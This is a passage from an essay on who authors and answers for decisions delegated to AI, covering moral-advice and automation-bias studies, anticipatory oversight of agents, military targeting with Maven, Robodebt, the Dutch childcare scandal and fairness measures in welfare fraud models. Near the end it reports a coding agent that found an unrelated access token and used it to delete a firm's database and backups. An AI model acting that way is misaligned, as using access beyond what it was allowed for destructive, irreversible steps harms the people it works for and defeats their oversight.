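After the Moscow experiment, one participant who had heard the AI's reasoning said that it had made the position clearer and had been "something of a hint", but insisted, "I felt that the authorship was mine." The same person had agreed that the AI knew more about morality than they did. Venerina and colleagues offer this single interview only as an illustration, but other results are consistent with it. In the group with the six actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from what people wrote on their private forms, so many of them were only going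 along with the others. Among people who heard the AI's reasoning, only 2.6% of spoken answers differed, so they seem to have believed what they said. Venerina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

Someone who changes her mind because she has weighed a good argument and accepted its conclusion is still the author of her decision, and she is right to feel that the judgment is her own. Someone who would have accepted the opposite recommendation just as readily may mistakenly feel the same way.

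How responsible people feel is no better a guide to how much the machine has shaped their choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to pick one of six actions. For some participants, an AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Every action in the last emergency led to a crash, so all participants had experienced a failure when they rated their own responsibility.

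People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, but they did not hold the system's developer any more responsible. The paper gives no effect size, but its test statistic implies that the number of available actions accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ranked ratings, which is a large share. People with two actions felt no less responsible than people with six, although the system had removed four possibilities before they could choose. A recruiter who sees only two candidates might feel that the choice was fully hers, even if the software had hidden a better candidate. Faas and colleagues warn designers against exploiting this by offering pseudo-choices, which leave people feeling responsible without giving them any real control.

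Blame follows a different pattern again. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a person who processed bank loans in a team with either an AI system or another employee. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not show which member had caused it. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

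In studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, people assigned more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another person. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points across the studies, or 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. When people judged an employee called Jo, they assigned her 64 points if she worked with an AI and 55 if she worked with a colleague. When they imagined themselves in her place, they assigned themselves 56 points with an AI and 45 with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to the belief that an AI has less freedom to act than a person. In the study that measured this belief, it accounted for a little under half of the effect.

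There are limits to how far these results generalize. Every scenario involved bank loans, the researchers did not register their predictions in advance, and the scale let participants assign blame to only two parties. Participants might have held Jo less responsible if they could have assigned some of the responsibility to the manager who bought the system. Still, the findings fit the drone experiment reasonably well, because in both, people linked responsibility to freedom to choose. An employee who appears free to override an AI is easy to blame, even if she had little freedom in practice.

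How much someone feels like a decision's author, how much the machine influenced her and how much blame she gets therefore do not always match. An organisation that asks staff whether they feel responsible will learn little about how much its software influences them. If it relies on whom colleagues blame, it may punish the wrong person.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Organisations usually defend human review on more practical grounds, saying that a person will notice when the machine is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, makes this doubtful. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people were mostly unable to carry out the required oversight, and that their presence made flawed systems look more legitimate. The research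 he drew on concerned older and simpler software.

Later experiments give little reason for more confidence. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between applicants for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases.

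The drone experiment is a poorer test of whether people catch errors, because the system always left the correct action available until the final emergency, when no action would have worked. But it shows that a reviewer may add little. Accuracy improved only when one action remained, and people could then only accept it or do nothing. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight in such an arrangement, since the person neither improves the result nor has enough control to be responsible for it.

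Reviewers are useful only if they override an algorithm when it is wrong, so more overriding is not always better. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### A test for authorship

A reviewer's approval rate does not show whether they are still making the decisions themselves. Imagine two recruiters whose software makes an unsound recommendation 4% of the time. One approves 95% of the sound recommendations and 93% of the unsound ones. The other approves 98% of the sound ones and only 20% of the unsound ones. Both approve about 95% overall, so they look the same in the firm's records, although the first is barely checking and the second catches most of the mistakes.

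To tell whether a recruiter is judging her software's recommendations or only assenting to them, the firm would have to know which recommendations were unsound. It could mix in fictitious applications and choose at random which of them get a bad recommendation. The recruiter would record her own view of each applicant before seeing the software's, and the firm would compare how often she then moves towards sound recommendations with how often she moves towards unsound ones. If she moves towards both equally often, she is assenting.

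A recruiter could pass this test and still not be an author, because she might be skilled at checking applications against a definition of "high performer" that she has never thought about. The fictitious applications should therefore include some in which the software applies the firm's standard correctly but the result is hard to defend, such as a low rank for the applicant who cared for a parent. An author would at least question the standard. A further step, based on Hills's list, is to give the recruiter similar cases a few weeks later, without the software, and ask her for a decision and a reason. If she can give both, the judgment has become hers, even if it first came from the software.

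No experiment so far measures all of this. Landes and colleagues come closest, because they recorded judgments before and after the advice and varied the quality of the reasons. But their participants were not responsible for anyone and did not have to apply their conclusions to a new case.

### Deciding before the agent acts

The test assumes that a person sees each proposal before it takes effect. This is often impractical with AI agents, which take many small steps towards a goal. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. The agent would save her little time if she approved every message, but if she only checked overall patterns occasionally, she might discover a harm after it was done.

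They propose that she do much of her overseeing before the agent starts, by writing a "normative agenda". It sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh in cases the rules don't cover, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reads the record of what it did and revises the agenda. Suppose the agent declines many meetings in a week, each for a sensible reason, but most of the people it turns away are students who asked at short notice. Together, these refusals conflict with her duty to supervise her students. She may realise only from the record that she never wrote this duty into the agenda.

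Baum and colleagues write about oversight and answerability, but their proposal suggests that authorship can also move to an earlier stage. The head of the group is a plausible author of the week's refusals if she decided how students' requests should rank against journalists' and checks whether the agent ranks them that way. Walton, by contrast, wants a person to accept each proposal before the agent acts on it. That seems excessive for routine messages that she can easily correct, but she can keep the requirement for serious ones, for instance by making the agent stop for her approval before it sends an unpublished manuscript outside the group. She would also need a rule about patterns, such as an alert after the third student refused in a week, because a rule applied to one message at a time would miss them.

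On this account she must answer for harms within her role even when she was not at fault. Shoemaker would object that nobody can be answerable for a leak she had no opportunity to prevent. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. That is a good reason to expect an explanation from her, but it does not make her the author of a leak that expresses no judgment of hers. She is at fault if she wrote a careless agenda or never read the record, but the provider has to answer if the system could not represent her instructions properly or the agent did not follow them.

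Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the agenda could become "oversight theatre", a document that nobody uses and that is kept only to satisfy an inspector. They also admit that employers may not provide the time and attention the work requires, and that a student the agent turned away needs a recognised right to complain. If a high-risk system cannot meet these conditions, they would postpone its use.

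### The Maven system in the Iran war

The claim that a human decides is much harder to defend in military targeting. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to press reports citing US officials. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

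Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

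A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this average does not show how long any one review took. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock could each have spent almost half an hour on a target, and officers may have examined some targets long before the war. Other targets may have got a few seconds. Only records of individual reviews could show whether people had time to judge each target properly.

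The two companies' replies don't settle the question either. Software can work as its makers intended while officers rely on it for something it cannot establish, such as whether a building is still used for the purpose listed in an old file. And a human can make the final decision simply by agreeing to a proposal. Investigators would need to know what the officer who approved the Minab strike could see, including whether the age of the intelligence was visible, and how often officers in that position rejected a target.

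If outdated intelligence was the cause, even a careful officer might have approved the strike, because she would have checked the proposal against the same old information. The more important judgments would then have come earlier, when people decided how recent the intelligence had to be, who had to act on a warning, and how many targets to strike in a day. Baum and colleagues would put such choices in an agenda, and somebody can be asked to defend them. But their method relies on people inspecting what went wrong and revising the rules. The head of a research group can apologise to a student and offer another meeting, whereas in targeting the mistake that exposes a bad rule may already have killed people. Commanders would have to find such mistakes in exercises, with outdated files planted among the targets, before relying on the system in a war.

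In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz objects to treating responsibility mainly as a matter of design and legal compliance. She traces the word to the Latin for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean answering to the people an action affects, as humans rather than as data. Schwarz writes about military AI in general, but applied to Minab, her view would require someone to tell the children's families who made those earlier choices and why.

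## When justice should outweigh efficiency

A minister could deliberately delegate benefit decisions to software, understand how it makes them and defend her standards to anyone who asked, yet still treat claimants unjustly because the standards were unjust. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contains the best-known statement of the principle that justice comes before efficiency. Rawls wrote that unjust laws and institutions must be reformed or abolished, however efficient and well arranged they are. He meant the basic institutions of a society, such as its constitution and its economy, so it takes some work to apply his claim to an office that has a few days to decide which of ten thousand benefit claims to investigate.

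### A screen for fraudulent claims

Suppose 1% of those 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the office has software that flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. It will flag 80 of the 100 fraudulent claims and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. About 86% of the 575 people it flags are innocent, because honest claimants outnumber dishonest ones by 99 to one, and even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. An official could still easily take a flag as near proof, because the software is right about nearly 95% of all claims.

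The office could stop all 575 payments at once, or it could keep paying and give each person an hour's hearing. Suppose a hearing costs $100, each claimant receives $500 a fortnight, and the office can hear everyone within a fortnight. The hearings would cost $57,500, and the office would pay $40,000 to fraudulent claimants in the meantime, for a total of $97,500. Stopping the payments would keep $247,500 from honest people for a fortnight. They would get the money back later, but someone who lives on $250 a week may already have missed the rent. Even a person who gives justice no special weight would have good reason to prefer the hearings.

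### What priority could mean

The choice is harder if the software improves so that it still catches 80 fraudulent claims but wrongly flags only 40 honest ones. Hearings and continued payments to fraudsters would cost the office $52,000, while stopping payments would keep only $20,000 from honest people. Whether the office should still hold the hearings depends on what it means to put justice before efficiency.

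Letting justice outweigh efficiency could mean giving justice a heavy weight. The office would then count a dollar withheld from an honest claimant as worse than a dollar of public money lost, and it should hold the hearings if it counts the withheld dollar as more than 2.6 times as bad. This approach is flexible, but someone has to choose the weight, and a large enough saving will always outweigh the claimant's interest.

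Putting justice before efficiency could also mean setting a minimum that no saving can justify breaching, such as a rule that nobody loses the money they live on without a chance to be heard. The office would then hold the hearings whatever they cost, but it could look for cheaper ways to hold them, perhaps by hearing simple cases over the telephone.

On the strictest view, no gain in efficiency can make up for any loss of justice. Amodei's remark that society should never sacrifice legitimacy for efficiency is of this kind if he meant it literally. Rawls also ranked his principles of justice strictly above efficiency, but he meant them for a society's basic institutions. Giving justice absolute priority would have strange results in a benefits office. If a second hearing might save one more honest claimant in a thousand from a mistake, and a third might save another, the office would have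 to hold them all, even if that left no staff to pay benefits. Rawls's sentence about reform does not require this, since it concerns unjust institutions, not those that could be slightly more just.

A minimum standard of justice, which no savings can override, seems right for decisions about people's liberty or the money they live on. For smaller burdens, such as having to send in the same form twice, it seems enough to weigh justice against savings. One advantage of a minimum is that it does not depend on forecasts. Officials have to estimate savings before a system starts, when they know least about its mistakes and may badly want it approved.

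### Outcomes, procedures and individual cases

People also mean different things by a just decision. Some care about outcomes, meaning who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens and mistakes. Others care about procedure, such as whether the criteria are public and whether claimants can challenge an error. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, also considers the structure behind both, meaning who sets the system's aims and who has a say in building it. Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, discusses individual justice, the idea that officials should assess each case on its own merits rather than by generalising from other cases. He sees this as a reason to keep human judgment in decisions that algorithms help to make.

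A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. In one of Ahn's examples, hiring software recommends applicants from each group at the same rate, but rejected applicants have no way to correct a mistake. Conversely, a benefits office might give every flagged claimant a patient hearing while its software flags immigrants twice as often as other people. Each hearing would be fair, but honest immigrants would spend far more time in hearings than other honest claimants.

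Individual consideration can also conflict with consistency. One official may excuse a late form because the claimant's mother had just died, while another refuses the same excuse. Binns's idea is still a good reason to hold hearings, because a claimant may know something that nobody thought to include in the rules.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt, the system in Vredenburgh's example, between 2015 and 2019. By law, a person's benefit depended on her earnings in each fortnight, but the system took her wages from tax office records, often for a whole year, and spread them evenly across the fortnights. If the result was more than she had reported, she had to explain the difference or face a debt.

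An invented example shows the mistake. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, $26,000 in all. She then loses her job, receives a $500 fortnightly benefit for the second half, and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly earnings above $100. The system averages her wages over all 26 fortnights and gets $1,000 a fortnight, which would have reduced her benefit to $50. It therefore claims back $450 for each of the 13 fortnights she received the benefit, or $5,850, although she owes nothing.

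Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and then became a student. The department claimed $2,754 from her. After she went to court, it recalculated the overpayment as $1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid (2019), which represented her. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) adds that the department had been writing to her old address and had seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt.

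Her uneven income was normal for people on benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* gives figures from a study for the Royal Commission into the scheme. Among recipients with earnings, the share whose income stayed stable through the year ranged from under 3% of those on youth payments to between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Averaging was therefore wrong for nearly everyone with earnings.

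The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. Extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) show where the expected savings came from. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, checking each file, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week and leaving recipients to find the evidence. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online scheme had debts based on averaged income.

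Much of the efficiency thus came from moving work from officials to people less able to do it. The financial savings did not appear either. The government had expected $1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, most of it from this scheme. Approving a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about $751 million, which it had to refund. It will now pay up to $548.5 million more, on top of an earlier settlement of about $112 million. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* cites the Royal Commission's conclusion that the scheme cost the government a net $565 million.

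Robodebt ran on fixed business rules, not on AI in the sense of a system that learns. The Commission, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described the rules as "extremely rigid" and said they stayed in place until a person changed them. A more intelligent system would not have helped if its task had still been to divide a year's wages by 26. The case is still relevant to AI because the injustice came from the rule, the speed and the burden of proof, and an office could combine all three with a much more capable system.

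The scheme lost money, so in hindsight ordinary competence would have been enough to reject it, and its failure alone does not show that justice should outweigh efficiency. But in 2015 the officials who designed it forecast large savings, and anyone who merely gave fairness a heavy weight might have decided that the savings mattered more. A minimum standard of fairness would have ruled out the scheme without anyone having to show that the forecast was wrong.

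### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. For years, it demanded a whole year's benefit back from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, even if only a small part was missing. Judges upheld this reading of the law, and many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report on how the authority pursued fraud, concluded that the tax authority, the legislature and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

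The authority also made the choice that the benefits office faced in the invented example. It stopped payments to 232 families because it suspected the childminding agency they all used, and the families then had to show that they were entitled to the money. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for treating them harshly. A hearing before the payments stopped would have let the authority distinguish between the agency's conduct and each family's.

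The Dutch tax authority used an AI model that learned from past childcare benefit applications to pick out risky ones for officials to check. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged this discriminatory. But the demand for full repayment, which did much of the damage, came from how people interpreted the law. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the burden of investigation more fairly, but a parent who had made a small mistake would still have faced financial ruin.

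### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such injustices when it designed Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more mistakes among those it investigated, and avoid bias. It chose a model that people can interpret, with 15 inputs, none of which was the applicant's gender or ethnic background. An investigator would look at each flagged application, and no one would lose a benefit because of a flag alone. But investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

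Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city's first model was more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. The results come from the journalists' tests, which the city ran on its own data. The city corrected the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training, for example by giving less weight to cases in which an applicant with a non-Western nationality had turned out to need investigation. On test data, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

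The city then used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The number of investigations rose, but each was about as likely as before to find something. In November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

The pilot is weak evidence that nobody can build a fair model. Caseworkers had judged more than half of the applications in the training data worth investigating, but in ordinary work they flagged only about 7%. The city probably set the threshold for a flag too low, which it could have fixed. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but it shows that a model can look fair on old cases and be unfair on new ones.

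The city's decisions remained biased after it shelved the model, because caseworkers following the ordinary process were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men. If the model had found more mistakes and led to fewer wrongful investigations in every group, the city would have had reason to keep it for the sake of justice. The decision to stop was easy because the model was no more efficient than the caseworkers.

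The city had also consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project, according to a separate Lighthouse Reports article. Ahn judges such consultations by whether the risks people raise lead to design changes or a decision not to go ahead. Amsterdam listened to claimants before the pilot, which Robodebt's designers never did, but it went ahead and stopped only after the results disappointed its own staff.

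### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam had to choose what to equalise. Its first model produced these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
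| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

No adjustment could have equalised every measure. Suppose the invented screen from earlier catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims in each of two groups of 10,000 claimants. In the first group, 1% of claims are fraudulent and, as before, 86% of flags are wrong. In the second, 5% of claims are fraudulent, so the screen flags 400 fraudulent claims and 475 honest ones, and only 54% of flags are wrong. A flag is therefore much better evidence of fraud in the second group.

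The office could try to make a flag equally likely to indicate fraud in both groups. If it still caught 80% of fraud in each, it would have to flag 2,475 honest people in the second group instead of 475. An honest person in that group would have a 26% chance of being falsely flagged, compared with 5% in the first group.

The reason is arithmetical. Let *b* be the share of a group's claims that are fraudulent, its base rate. Let *c* be the share of fraud that the screen catches, *w* the share of flags that are wrong, and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags. Out of all the group's claims, the true flags are *cb* and the false flags are *f*(1 − *b*). The ratio of false flags to true ones is also *w*/(1 − *w*), so

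*f* = *c* × [*b*/(1 − *b*)] × [*w*/(1 − *w*)]

If *c* and *w* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, *f* must differ too. The only exception is a screen that never flags an honest claim. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved results of this kind about a decade ago. The mathematics shows that the gaps cannot all close while base rates differ and the model still makes false accusations. It does not support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another, since a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

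Base rates may be unreliable. The figures for Amsterdam's first model imply that people had judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones to be worth investigating. The city admitted that these judgments were partly subjective. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, that explains some of the difference. Rotterdam, which used a similar model, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that Rotterdam could have found the biases before using the model by examining the model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare.

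An office still has to choose a measure, and the best choice depends on what a flag does to people. An honest immigrant who faces a home visit can reasonably complain that an honest citizen was less likely to get one, which is a reason to equalise false flags among honest people. If a flag only offers someone extra help with a form, it matters more that the help goes to those who need it. The office can therefore make the conflict less serious by making flags less harmful. For example, if everyone keeps their payments until a hearing, a difference in false flags causes some unequal inconvenience rather than leaving more people in one group unable to buy food.

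### When delay is the injustice

Safeguards take time, and waiting harms poor people most. A family without savings may lose its home during the two months an official takes to consider its claim carefully. If the office takes the 575 hours for its hearings from the staff who approve new claims, and each new claim takes an hour, 575 people who have done nothing wrong will wait longer for their first payment. They could fairly ask why the office gave priority to justice for other people. The households in Flint that waited longer for safe pipes after the city stopped using its prediction tool had a similar complaint.

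Efficiency matters to justice because delay harms people. An office should count that harm as part of what justice requires, and should not defend a slow procedure just because it is careful. Justice and efficiency also don't conflict in the case of the bail algorithm that could have kept fewer people in jail with no more missed hearings, at least on those two measures.

The reply is much less convincing when the savings do not go to the people who bear the risk. Robodebt made accusations faster but did not get anyone's benefits to them sooner, and the government planned to put the savings towards its budget. A minister who defends a fast system on behalf of the poor should be able to say which poor people will receive something sooner because of it.

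Software can often speed up approvals without speeding up refusals. The screen leaves 9,425 of the 10,000 claims unflagged, and the office could pay them all the same day, though 20 of them would be fraudulent. If staff used to spend half an hour on every claim, the work took 5,000 hours. Giving each of the 575 flagged claimants a one-hour hearing takes 575 hours, which saves almost nine-tenths of that time. Real savings would be smaller, because some hearings lead to appeals and someone has to check a sample of the unflagged claims. But the calculation suggests that offices have to choose between speed and a fair hearing less often than their budgets make it seem.

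If the office approves a payment quickly, it may overpay someone by mistake and not discover it for three years, by which time she may have spent the money in good faith. An office that gains from fast payments should bear most of the cost of its own mistakes, because making her repay most of the money would only postpone the injustice.

### A forbidden boundary

Ahn's paper proposes a Forbidden-Boundary Principle, under which people specify in advance what an AI system may do and exclude acts that gravely infringe people's core rights or evade legitimate supervision, however useful those acts might be. Ahn takes the image from Genesis, in which the first humans may eat from any tree in the garden except one. The comparison is only an illustration, and the principle does not depend on religious belief.

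The proposal has two stages. Before an organisation uses a system, it checks for disqualifying faults, such as a serious infringement of basic rights, a breach of the law, or the lack of an independent way to correct mistakes, such as an appeal. If it finds one, or does not have enough evidence to rule one out, it withholds approval, however well the system scores on speed or anything else. It then compares the remaining systems on accuracy, cost, errors by group and accessibility.

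Once the system is running, separate software that the AI cannot alter checks each action the AI proposes before it takes effect, and allows, holds or denies it. If the software cannot determine whether a serious and irreversible action is permitted, it must hold or deny the action. After a serious violation, the system moves to a safe state and can restart only when an independent person approves.

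A benefits office could use this gate to enforce the rule about hearings by denying any instruction to stop a payment unless the file contains a record of a hearing. Software can check for the record but cannot tell whether the official listened. Ahn accepts that words like "harm" and "infringement" are too abstract for a machine to apply, so people must translate them into events it can observe, and must disclose what the translation leaves out.

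It is also unclear what a safe state would be. A claimant keeps her money if the gate holds a proposal to stop her payment, but goes without if it holds a proposal to start one. Ahn recognises that interruptions can cause harm, including the denial of legitimate services, and wants tests to measure this. For a benefits office, the safe state should probably be to continue existing payments and make small emergency payments on new claims until a person decides. Nobody has built or tested the proposed system, so there is no evidence of how many harmful or legitimate actions it would block.

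The greater difficulty is that people can ignore or conceal a boundary. Robodebt's designers already had one, since the law required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. In 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the law. The next year's Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that no change in the law was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. If the department had controlled an automatic gate, its staff would presumably have programmed it to allow averaging. Ahn would have one group write the rules and another approve restarts,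 with outside audits, but auditors can be misled, as the Ombudsman was.

Claimants took years to enforce the boundary. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those debts but kept using averaging for everyone else. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, which could have shown other people with false debts that someone had already won. The government gave way only after Amato and another recipient took it to the Federal Court. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important social security decisions, and that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review.

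## Applying the principles inside organisations

Lawyers, policy officials and the staff who drafted the letters all had a part in Robodebt. Two officials intentionally misled others about it, but much of the rest probably felt like ordinary office work to the people doing it.

All four principles are easiest to follow when one person chooses to delegate, understands the system, judges its standards and answers for the results. In an organisation, different people often do these things. Some of them work for a supplier, and some have left by the time anyone discovers a harm.

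### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. Matthias's responsibility gap arises because nobody has enough control over a learning machine, but the problem of many hands can arise even when people control their own parts well, because nobody looks after the whole.

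Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, describes a hiring process in which a data scientist designs the model, personnel specialists choose its variables, and an outside company supplies the technology. Recruiters interpret the recommendations, managers approve the appointment, and compliance officers confirm that everyone followed the rules. Each can explain their own contribution, but none can account for the whole decision. Suppose the model marks an applicant down for two years spent caring for a parent. The specialists may have assumed the data scientist would test for such effects, while the data scientist assumed the specialists wanted employment gaps to count.

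Using an AI agent can involve several more companies at once. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, Aquino (2026) describes how PocketOS, a small firm that runs software for car rental companies, lost its main database and the backups in April 2026. A coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage. Cursor made the agent, Anthropic made the model behind it, and Railway hosted the storage. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, an agent's developer can make it ask before deleting anything, and a hosting company can require a person to confirm a deletion. Any one of these precautions might have been enough, so each of these three companies can blame the other two.

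Suppliers' contracts usually make the user responsible for what an agent does. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined suppliers' terms of service and found that they treat an agent's actions as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did unprompted. The paper argues that organisations should instead record separately who started an action, who approved the plan, who carried it out and who put the result into use. Such records would have helped PocketOS only partly, because nobody had planned the deletion and so there was no plan to approve. They would at least have shown that the agent proposed the deletion and carried it out without any person intervening.

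According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a paper in the journal Digital Society calls the general pattern a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility drains away over the steps of an agent's work. If Porter is right, the metaphor is misleading, because everyone who decided to delegate must still answer, however many steps follow. But knowledge is lost between steps. The person who approves a payment at the end may not know that an earlier model guessed the claimant's income because a document was missing.

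Targets add another difficulty. The director of a benefits office may decide that its software should pay people what the law entitles them to. If her operations manager has a target of closing 300 claims a day, he may adjust the software to refuse incomplete claims immediately, because a refusal also counts as closing a claim. The office then refuses more people, though neither of them decided that it should. An article from the World Economic Forum (2026) argues that agents rarely fail by breaking down, and that the real danger is "hyper-competence applied to a flawed metric". PocketOS suffered a more ordinary failure, so "rarely" may be too strong, but the warning about targets is sound. An organisation that wants to know who authored its standard has to look at both the policy its director signed and the targets its managers work to.

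### The employee nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in 2019 that people who work alongside automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone". They absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and robot swarms, applies the term to an operator who is blamed because she was nearest, although a much wider arrangement of people and technology produced the failure.

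In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. American accident investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when they monitor automation. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but Uber had given her a task that people predictably do badly, and she was the only one to face criminal punishment.

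Most people who answer for decisions delegated to AI never see an accident. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers who regularly used AI or other decision software. Six were doctors who used the software as an assistant. They made and answered for the final decision, and mainly wanted to know when the software might be unreliable. Five worked in finance, where software approved or refused loans and they had to explain its decisions to customers. The other five worked with systems that scheduled staff, allocated resources or made recommendations that their employers expected them to follow.

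The finance workers were in the most awkward position. One loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances. The software approved one and refused the other, and he could only tell the customer that he did not know why. Two branch managers had seen customers go bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the software had not taken the cause into account, but they had few ways to add such information or correct the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes although the authority to decide has moved to the software.

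People can also keep the authority to decide but find it hard to exercise. A recruiting director told the researchers that once the system had recommended someone, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending", while accepting the recommendation needed no explanation. His firm could truthfully say that people were free to disagree, although its records would show that they seldom did.

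The study is small, and each kind of system came mostly from one industry, so it cannot show whether the finance workers' trouble came from the software or from banking. Loan officers in some banks presumably passed on a distant committee's refusals long before such software existed, though they could perhaps contact the committee. The researchers also did not interview customers or anyone who had bought the systems. But SmarterArticles reports a similar finding from a field study by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić, conducted over several years in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Workers had to justify decisions the AI had made, and this tended to push them into agreeing with it when they had no chance to learn from the people who heard their explanations.

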